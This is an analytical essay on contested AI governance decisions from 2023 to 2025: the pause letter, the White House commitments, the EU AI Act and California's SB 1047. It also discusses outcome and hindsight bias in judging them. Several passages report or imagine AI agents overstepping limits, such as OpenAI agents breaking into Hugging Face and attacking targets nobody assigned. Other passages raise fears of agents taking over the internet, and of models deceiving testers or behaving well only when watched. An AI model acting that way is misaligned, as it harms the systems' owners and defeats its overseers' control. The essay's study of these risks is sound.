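# Contested AI Governance Decisions of 2023 to 2025 in Hindsight

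## The four decisions and how to judge a decision after its outcome is known

In 2023 and 2024, governments, companies and campaigners made four choices about advanced AI that people were still arguing about at the end of 2026. Campaigners published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. With no law in place, the White House relied on promises from companies. The European Union added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act, and California's legislature passed a safety bill that the governor then vetoed. More than two years of events have followed each choice, but we mostly can't judge the choices by those events alone, because how well a choice turns out doesn't always reflect how carefully it was made.

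### Three terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the data, and each adjustment requires multiplications and additions. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days.

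A compute threshold applies a legal rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. It appeals to lawmakers because a company can work out how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But compute is only a stand-in for danger. As training methods improve, a new model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

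### The four decisions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023. The signatories wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs had to decide whether to pause, and governments had to decide whether to impose a pause if the labs did not. People disputed whether the danger justified a pause and whether anyone could enforce one. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time, did not explain how anyone could verify it.

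In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments and a plan for an executive order and legislation. People disagreed about whether promises could substitute for a law, even temporarily.

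The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with stricter rules for riskier systems. In December 2023, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a text that also covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities. The contested point was whether a law should regulate the model itself or only how people use it.

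California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state and keep the ability to switch their models off. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) identified the compute threshold as the central issue, asking whether the state should single out models by the cost and number of computations used to develop them or by the risks they actually pose.

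### Timeline, April 2021 to December 2026

Most of the European dates are from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

- 21 April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 22 March 2023: The date on the pause letter. The press reports it by 29 March.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
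- 9 December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- July 2025: The EU's Code of Practice appears, which model providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. In California, Wiener expands a second bill, SB 53, on the advice of experts whom Newsom had convened, as Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* records.
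- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which is narrower than SB 1047. Industry lobbying had weakened it, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.
- 29 June 2026: The Council approves a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
- July 2026: An OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, days before the EU's enforcement powers begin, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported.
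- 2 August 2026: The EU can now enforce its general-purpose rules.
- 24 August 2026: The EU's AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The same day, news breaks that OpenAI wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).
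- 18 September 2026: News of an order from Newsom that revives parts of the bill he vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).
- November 2026: The European Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).
- 2 December 2026: An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent begins to apply.

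### A sound bet that loses

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man who chooses an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 and gets nothing. The gamble was worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he was right to take it if he cared about average winnings and could afford to miss the $200.

That happens to one in five people who gamble. If 200 people face the same choice and half of them gamble, the gamblers collect about $24,000 in total, while the cautious half collect exactly $20,000. About 20 gamblers get nothing, but they chose just as well as the 80 or so who won. Decision quality, in this sense, is how good a choice was given the person's aims and the information and alternatives available at the time. Aims matter because if the man owes $200 in rent tomorrow, he should take the certain money.

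Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate the man's thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. They told the raters that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble and that he knew nothing they didn't. On average, raters gave the same decision to gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They gave the safe choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

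A loss on a fair wheel with known odds should not change an observer's judgment of the bet. In politics nobody knows the odds, so a failure is some evidence about the quality of a decision, but often not much. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that careful policies succeed 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, and that an observer initially thinks a policy is equally likely to be either. If the policy fails, the probability that it was careful falls from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. If the success rates were 90% and 30%, it would fall to about 13%. A result is therefore strong evidence about a decision only when care makes a large difference to the result, and the results of AI policy also depend heavily on rival companies, other governments and technical surprises.

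### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. In their best-known experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical decisions to rate from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The experimenters asked the last eight students about this afterwards, and seven agreed that the outcome should not count,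 although those seven had also shown the bias.

The original sample of twenty students was tiny, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people and showed each person only one ending, so that nobody could remember and copy an earlier answer. The gap between the success and failure groups was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions and larger than in the original study.

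Baron and Hershey allow that a bad outcome can still be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a reason to hide it. That exception matters here because AI companies know things about their own models that outsiders don't.

Hindsight bias instead distorts probability estimates. Once people know how something turned out, they think it was more likely all along. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Twenty students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Another 20, who read that the British had won, put it at 57.2%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38.4%, against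 21.3% from the uninformed group. In all 24 comparisons across four such stories, students gave an ending a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff told students in a further experiment to answer as if they had not known the ending, the gap shrank only to 9.2 points.

Attempts to replicate this paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians on the "answer as if you didn't know" version and found no significant difference, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The size of the bias in this design is therefore uncertain. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty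 Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers many other experimental and real-world settings where researchers have found the bias. He concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

### Five questions

One way to do that reconstruction is to ask the same questions, in the same order, about each decision.

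1. What was the stated aim? A campaign that wants to halt training and a campaign that wants to start a public argument deserve different marks for the same result. Stated aims can be insincere, but they are at least on paper.
2. What was known then? Newsom could not have known in September 2024 about a break-in that happened in July 2026. He could weigh the arguments that people had already put to him about what such models might do.
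3. What alternatives were open? A choice is only better or worse than something else the same people could have done. A governor can sign a bill or veto it, but he can't rewrite it on his desk.
4. What happened, and what would probably have happened otherwise? The second half of this is the counterfactual. The effect of a decision is the difference between the two, which may be far smaller than everything that came after it.
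5. Which predictions by supporters and critics came true? People on both sides made claims about the future in order to win the argument. Checking those claims shows who understood the technology and the politics better, and that is useful for the next decision even where it can't settle whether the last one was sound.

### Why policies are harder to score than forecasts

Weather forecasters are easy to score. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and the average of a few hundred scores is a much better measure of a forecaster's skill than any single score. A policy decision is harder to score because it happens once, usually with no stated probability and no agreed test of success. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who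 claims that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. Nobody can prove either figure wrong, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%.

A single decision can also have several aims. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but also that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and should not thwart the technology's promise. If the industry thrives but a serious incident also happens, the veto has served one aim and perhaps hurt the other. Whether it was right overall then depends on how much weight each aim deserves, which Newsom never specified. The White House list has the same problem because it includes both security testing before release and a promise to build AI that helps with cancer and climate change.

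These decisions also have no control group. A hospital can put the death rate of an operation at 8% because surgeons have performed it many times, but California decided on SB 1047 only once. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in and that Wiener considers this a mistake. He may be right, but showing that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in would require working out what OpenAI would have done differently under a law that never took effect. Likewise, two years without such an incident would not have shown that the veto was wise.

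Most of the people who tell these stories took part in them. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), published on the day of the veto, a co-sponsor of the bill lamented the loss of the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails on AI. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Both statements depend on what would have happened if the bill had become law, which nobody could observe. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress in November 2026, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also publishes the newsletter in which Uuk follows the AI Act.

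Such people are often the best-informed witnesses, but their memories can mislead even when they are honest. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various results were, then asked them weeks or months later to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. So what someone wrote about AI in 2023 is better evidence of what they expected at the time than anything they recall in 2026.

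## The pause letter of March 2023: what it asked and what critics said then

The pause letter called for a halt of at least six months that would be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The letter set no maximum length for the pause and did not say what would end it.

The letter called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. The Future of Life Institute cited four precedents for stopping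 a technology: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

The letter also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their compute grew. The letter's response was that "that point is now."

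The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March with plans for further updates, explained what the letter meant. The pause covered only the training of new, larger models. Other research could go on, companies could keep selling what they had already released, and only a very small number of developers would have to stop anything. The FAQs suggested using training compute to define "more powerful than GPT-4", so that a pause might apply to training runs above some threshold. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw the text when the Institute asked them to sign.

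### Who signed

Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatures on the letter's first day, and *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total above 50,000 within two months. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The gap between the last two counts may consist of names that the Institute had not yet checked or later removed.

The Future of Life Institute had reason to check the letter's signatures, because someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and pranksters added names to it. The Institute's Anthony Aguirre told Pirate Wires that the signatures of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and of Bill Gates were fake and that the Institute had removed them. Asia Business Daily reported that the list also included, for a while, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the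 letter (*'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*). The fake signatures were embarrassing, but they have little bearing on whether the letter's demand was a good one.

### What the signatories hoped for

That September, Max Tegmark, a physicist and the Institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop. Executives had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". He told Albergotti (2023) the same week, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He thought many were anxious about AI but afraid of sounding like Luddites.

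In its FAQ in March, the Future of Life Institute described a "central hope" that the racing companies would stop and coordinate, as the letter demanded. The staff also wrote that new rules would take longer than six months, and that the letter could help channel the political will for them. Tegmark seems to have played down the first aim six months later, when it was convenient to do so because the pause hadn't happened. The FAQ is better evidence of the letter's aims because it stated both of them in the spring. Tegmark still told The Guardian that work on more powerful models had to pause until they could meet agreed safety standards.

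Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories in April and May 2023. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and many were not mainly worried about human extinction. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The respondents shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and a wish to say so in public. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to reach regulators or the public.

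Struckman and Kupiec wrote this for a university course, and the quarter or so of people who answered may differ from those who didn't. By the time of the interviews, the labs had ignored the letter for a month, so some people may have lowered their expectations. Still, it would be odd for nearly everyone to have forgotten high hopes so quickly.

Campaigners can reasonably ask for more than they expect to get, but the request still needs to be a good idea because somebody might grant it. In 2023, most critics argued about the request itself.

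### The objections and the replies

Many critics thought nobody could enforce a pause. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called it "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, and he did not want them pausing technologies they didn't understand. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said of proposals to pull the plug that she was "not sure there is a single plug". *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023), published the day after the letter came out, quotes both. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023).

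The Institute answered Mitchell by pointing to the compute threshold. On enforcement, Tegmark told Albergotti that very few companies make the necessary chips and that the data centres are large enough to detect from space. Governments could start by requiring chip sellers to identify their big buyers. This is a sensible plan for a later pause, but in March 2023 the signatories were still asking for computing power to be tracked, so an immediate pause would have depended mostly on the word of a few companies.

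Others worried that competitors would overtake the companies that paused. "Do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" asked the investor Daniel Petre, whom Meyer also quoted. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The South China Morning Post reported that he preferred to get everyone together quickly to discuss guardrails. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. Tegmark later added that China had restrained its own technology companies more than America had.

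The first part of that reply holds only if the pause ends after six months, and the staff had conceded that the rules they wanted would take longer. Labs that resumed on schedule would do so without most of those rules, while waiting for the rules would give China more than six months. Anyone who wanted the longer pause therefore needed an answer about China that didn't depend on how long the pause lasted. Tegmark's claim that the Chinese government had its own reasons to hold back was such an answer, but it was much less certain.

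At MIT in April, Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that an early version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying. If so, a six-month ban on training would have changed little at OpenAI, though it would also have been easy for the company to accept. Altman agreed with part of the letter. Business Insider reported that he told the same audience OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between finishing its training and releasing it. But that delayed a release, whereas the signatories wanted to stop training.

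Safety researchers made a similar argument, that a pause would do more good later, when models are closer to being dangerous, because researchers learn more from experimenting on advanced models. The Institute's FAQ has no entry on timing. The closest answer is that political preparation takes years and has to start early, which is true but doesn't require anyone to stop training.

Some people suspected the signatories' motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, argued that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI and gave other companies, including some that employed signatories, time to catch up. The heads of two other AI labs, Stability AI and Conjecture, had signed, as had Elon Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the Institute. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". There's no good way to know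 what the signatories privately wanted, but the pause would have favored OpenAI's competitors whatever their motives. They could have spent the six months catching up to GPT-4, though not passing it if they complied, while OpenAI could not have moved ahead.

The angriest criticism came from researchers whose work the Institute had cited. The letter's first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, published a reply that week. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They were concerned that companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating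 power. They wanted laws that made developers disclose their training data and model designs and held them responsible for their products' outputs (Coldewey, 2023, *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, likewise said that the focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need".

Tegmark replied that people should take both kinds of risk seriously, and that citing a paper did not mean its authors endorsed the letter. In the FAQ, staff pointed out that the Institute had also supported work on present harms, including the EU AI Act. The underlying disagreement was over whether alarm about runaway machines would take politicians' attention away from discrimination and labour rights, or make them more willing to regulate AI in general, which would help both causes. Neither side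 had much evidence for its view.

People who worried about present harms disagreed about whether to sign. NPR (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, signed although he feared superintelligence less than the widespread use of "mediocre AI" by criminals and propagandists. Murray, at the University of California, Irvine, interviewed a language-model researcher who similarly feared that companies would rely on models that seemed more intelligent than they were. The researcher refused to sign because he thought the letter neglected concrete dangers and practical plans.

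Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He had spent two decades warning that superhuman AI would be lethal, and in TIME on 29 March he wrote that if anyone built it under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that making it safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that there would be no second attempt. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He proposed a legal ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved, so it would not go out of date as a fixed threshold would. He also said countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

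Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, and the Institute never claimed that six months would be enough. They disagreed about whether a modest first step leads to larger ones. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his own plan, so he can't easily fault the Institute for choosing a milder one that might have had a chance.

### The debate of autumn 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate about pausing AI among people who already thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the pause the letter proposed, although many participants had signed the letter. It was a compromise between several positions, and they had signed to support one of those. The summary sorts the proposals into five kinds.

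The letter asked for a simple pause. Participants thought this would achieve little, since most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. It might also do harm through compute overhang. Chips keep improving while training stops, so when training restarts, AI jumps ahead all at once instead of improving in small steps that researchers can study. The size of this effect depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by about 15% in six months and becomes 16 times as large in ten years. Overhang is therefore a weak argument against the letter's six-month minimum but a strong one against a long ban, though companies could make the jump bigger by stockpiling chips.

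A surgical pause would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety research is most useful. It would last a little less than the lead that careful developers have over reckless ones. If the careful developers were two years ahead, they could stop for almost two years and still be ahead. The leading lab could do this alone. But nobody knows when AI is about to become dangerous, or exactly how large the lead is.

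David Manheim and others preferred a regulatory pause, which would last until governments had an agency like the US drug regulator. The agency would readily approve small models and test frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking computers or copying themselves. This at least gives the pause a purpose and an end, which the letter lacked. The tests would not work on a model clever enough to deceive the testers. That possibility led others, including Rob Bensinger, to defend a total stop, which might last a few decades before cheap chips and better methods made it impossible to enforce.

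In her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argued against any pause. She thought researchers make AI safe by testing their methods on real models, and that a pause would leave them with old ones. Much of the theory from before such models existed had, in her view, led to dead ends. She also took it as a good sign that developers had taught language models to behave fairly well. She expected a realistic pause to leave out some countries, so the researchers who cared least about safety would move to them or secretly use computers there. Others would get around the rules by building models that were within the size limit but used their size more efficiently. Politicians would decide when to lift the pause, probably in a hurry and for reasons unrelated to safety.

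*Pause For Thought* also gives the replies. Manheim answered that most arms treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that countries had successfully banned human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. Several people said that a chatbot's good behaviour proves nothing, because a model with other goals would also behave well towards the people who control it. Belrose's case is mainly about a government ban lasting years, so it counts against the moratorium that the signatories wanted as a fallback, but much less against a few companies waiting six months.

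Manheim concluded that people disagreed mostly about what would happen and much less about values. That is encouraging, because events can correct a mistaken forecast.

### Predictions to check

No pause followed the letter, so nobody can observe what one would have done. But the arguments on both sides also rest on claims that later events could support or contradict.

1. No leading lab would stop voluntarily. Critics, Tegmark and most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed agreed on this.
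2. OpenAI would not train GPT-5 "for some time". If it started within six months of the letter, Altman was wrong and the pause would have had more effect than he suggested.
3. Chinese developers would keep going and take the lead if America stopped. The part that can be checked is how far behind they were. If the gap stayed well above six months, the Institute was right that a short pause was affordable.
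4. Competitors would use the time to catch up with OpenAI. Signatories who went on to build larger models themselves would make this suspicion look more reasonable, though it still wouldn't prove that they had signed for that reason.
5. A line drawn at GPT-4's compute would soon stop working, because developers would get better results from less. The test is whether models below the line overtake GPT-4.
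6. Talk of extinction would crowd out action on present harms. If so, laws on discrimination, deepfakes and workers' rights should have stalled while laws on catastrophic risk advanced.
7. Better models would make for better safety research, as Belrose expected. Her opponents expected models that behave well only while people are watching.
8. The letter would make it respectable to worry about AI in public. Ng, who opposed it, complained in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that it had received far more attention than it deserved, which is early evidence that it did. Since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people at the same time, it's hard to say how much of the change was due to the letter.

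Yudkowsky's main prediction is harder to check. He said that everyone would die if somebody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions of 2023, so people's survival before anyone builds one is not evidence against him. His estimate that safety would take decades is easier to check, because researchers can report how well they understand and control their current models.

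## What followed the pause letter, from 2023 to the slowdown calls of 2026

No AI company paused. In May 2023, well within the six months the signatories had asked for, Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. A year after the letter came out, Aguirre (2024) admitted in *The Pause Letter*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, that the labs had, if anything, sped up.

Altman seems to have been right that OpenAI was not about to train GPT-5. The company announced in May 2024 that it had only recently begun training its next frontier model, so a pause in 2023 would probably have delayed Google more than OpenAI.

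Musk turned out to be the most awkward signatory. He had registered an AI company in Nevada a couple of weeks before the letter's date, and in July 2023 he announced it as xAI. It went on to train models much larger than GPT-4. That fits the suspicion that some signatories wanted time to catch up, but someone can sincerely think a race is dangerous and still enter it because he expects the other competitors to be worse.

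Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks companies founded over safety concerns have repeatedly ended up joining the AI race. In AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he recalled that Musk helped start OpenAI because he thought Google was neglecting safety. Some OpenAI staff then left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was neglecting it too, and within two years they were racing as well. Hendrycks concluded that nobody could get the companies to pause voluntarily. He suggested building a "pause button" in advance, in case AI started to look much more dangerous.

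### Did the letter put AI risk on the political agenda?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, told AIM it had been a success because it "put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda". He described the six-month pause as just something concrete to get the discussion going. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and another signatory, thought politicians could now discuss the harms of AI without seeming extreme. Both men may be right, but having signed the letter, they had an obvious reason to believe it mattered.

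Aguirre pointed to what governments did in the year after the letter. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act almost two years before the letter.

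The letter also had a lot of competition for attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was much easier to sign because it didn't ask anyone to do anything. A politician who had dismissed the letter as the work of outsiders could hardly dismiss the statement on the same grounds, since the heads of the leading labs had agreed that their own technology might cause human extinction.

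Polls can't separate these causes. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in the summer of 2023. The figure was still about half in 2025. But ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the letter and the extinction statement all fell between the first two surveys. In early April 2023, about seven in ten Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause. YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, so the answers show that people liked the idea when they heard it, but not that the letter had changed their minds. Even polls taken just before and after the letter's publication would have trouble separating its effect from that of GPT-4, which had come out only two weeks earlier.

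The letter probably mattered most in the nine weeks before the extinction statement, when reporters could put its specific demand to officials and executives, who then had to explain why they opposed it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed people anyway, and the lab leaders might well have signed the later statement without the earlier letter. The political debate would likely have happened without the letter, which perhaps brought it forward by weeks or months.

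### The charge of crying wolf

By the end of 2024, AI safety advocates faced a different complaint. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said on a conference panel that they had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo compared fears about AI to old fears about trains and electricity.

It is mostly unfair to criticize the pause letter as a failed prediction. The signatories gave no date for a catastrophe and did not predict that GPT-4 or its successor would cause one. They wanted precautions against a possible catastrophe, and someone who buys fire insurance hasn't made a failed prediction if the house doesn't burn down within a year. The comparison with trains is also weak. Victorian doctors worried that rail travel might drive passengers mad, but no group of leading engineers warned that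 trains could cause human extinction.

Still, people can lose credibility by asking for strict precautions too soon, even if they never predict anything. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed outside audits and a duty to pause for some models trained with as little as 10^23 operations. Meta had already released a model above that line, and no catastrophe followed. A permanent limit at the level of GPT-4 would also have hurt credibility, because companies would have spent years asking permission to build models that turned out to be fairly harmless. They would then have been less willing to stop the next time somebody asked.

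In January 2026, Amodei (2026) made a related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of "the least sensible voices" had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable. His main targets were sensational social media accounts and quasi-religious language, which doesn't describe the pause letter very well. In the same essay he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democratic world agreed to stop, authoritarian countries would simply continue, but eight months later he was calling for a slowdown himself.

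### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

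The Institute had corrected two weaknesses of the 2023 letter by naming the conditions for ending the ban and by targeting a much more dangerous kind of system than the next model after GPT-4. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had not signed in 2023, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

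The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and no government imposed a ban. The conditions for lifting the ban were also less definite than they looked. Some researchers will probably never agree that superintelligence is safe, so a government that took the "broad scientific agreement" condition seriously might have to keep the ban for decades. Some supporters may think that's right, but others could sign without accepting it because a ban on a technology that didn't exist yet required nothing of them that year.

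### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 AI developers began to ask for a slowdown. They worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build even better ones. On 4 June Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI might be able to do this on its own within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

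The next month, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in late July and 1,386 by September. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

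This request was more modest than the one in 2023, because the employees wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. It is similar to Hendrycks's pause button. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that it would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

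Berkowitz (2026) recalled in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that in August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

He gave two reasons. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. And the Hugging Face break-in showed that a large group of AI agents could attack targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

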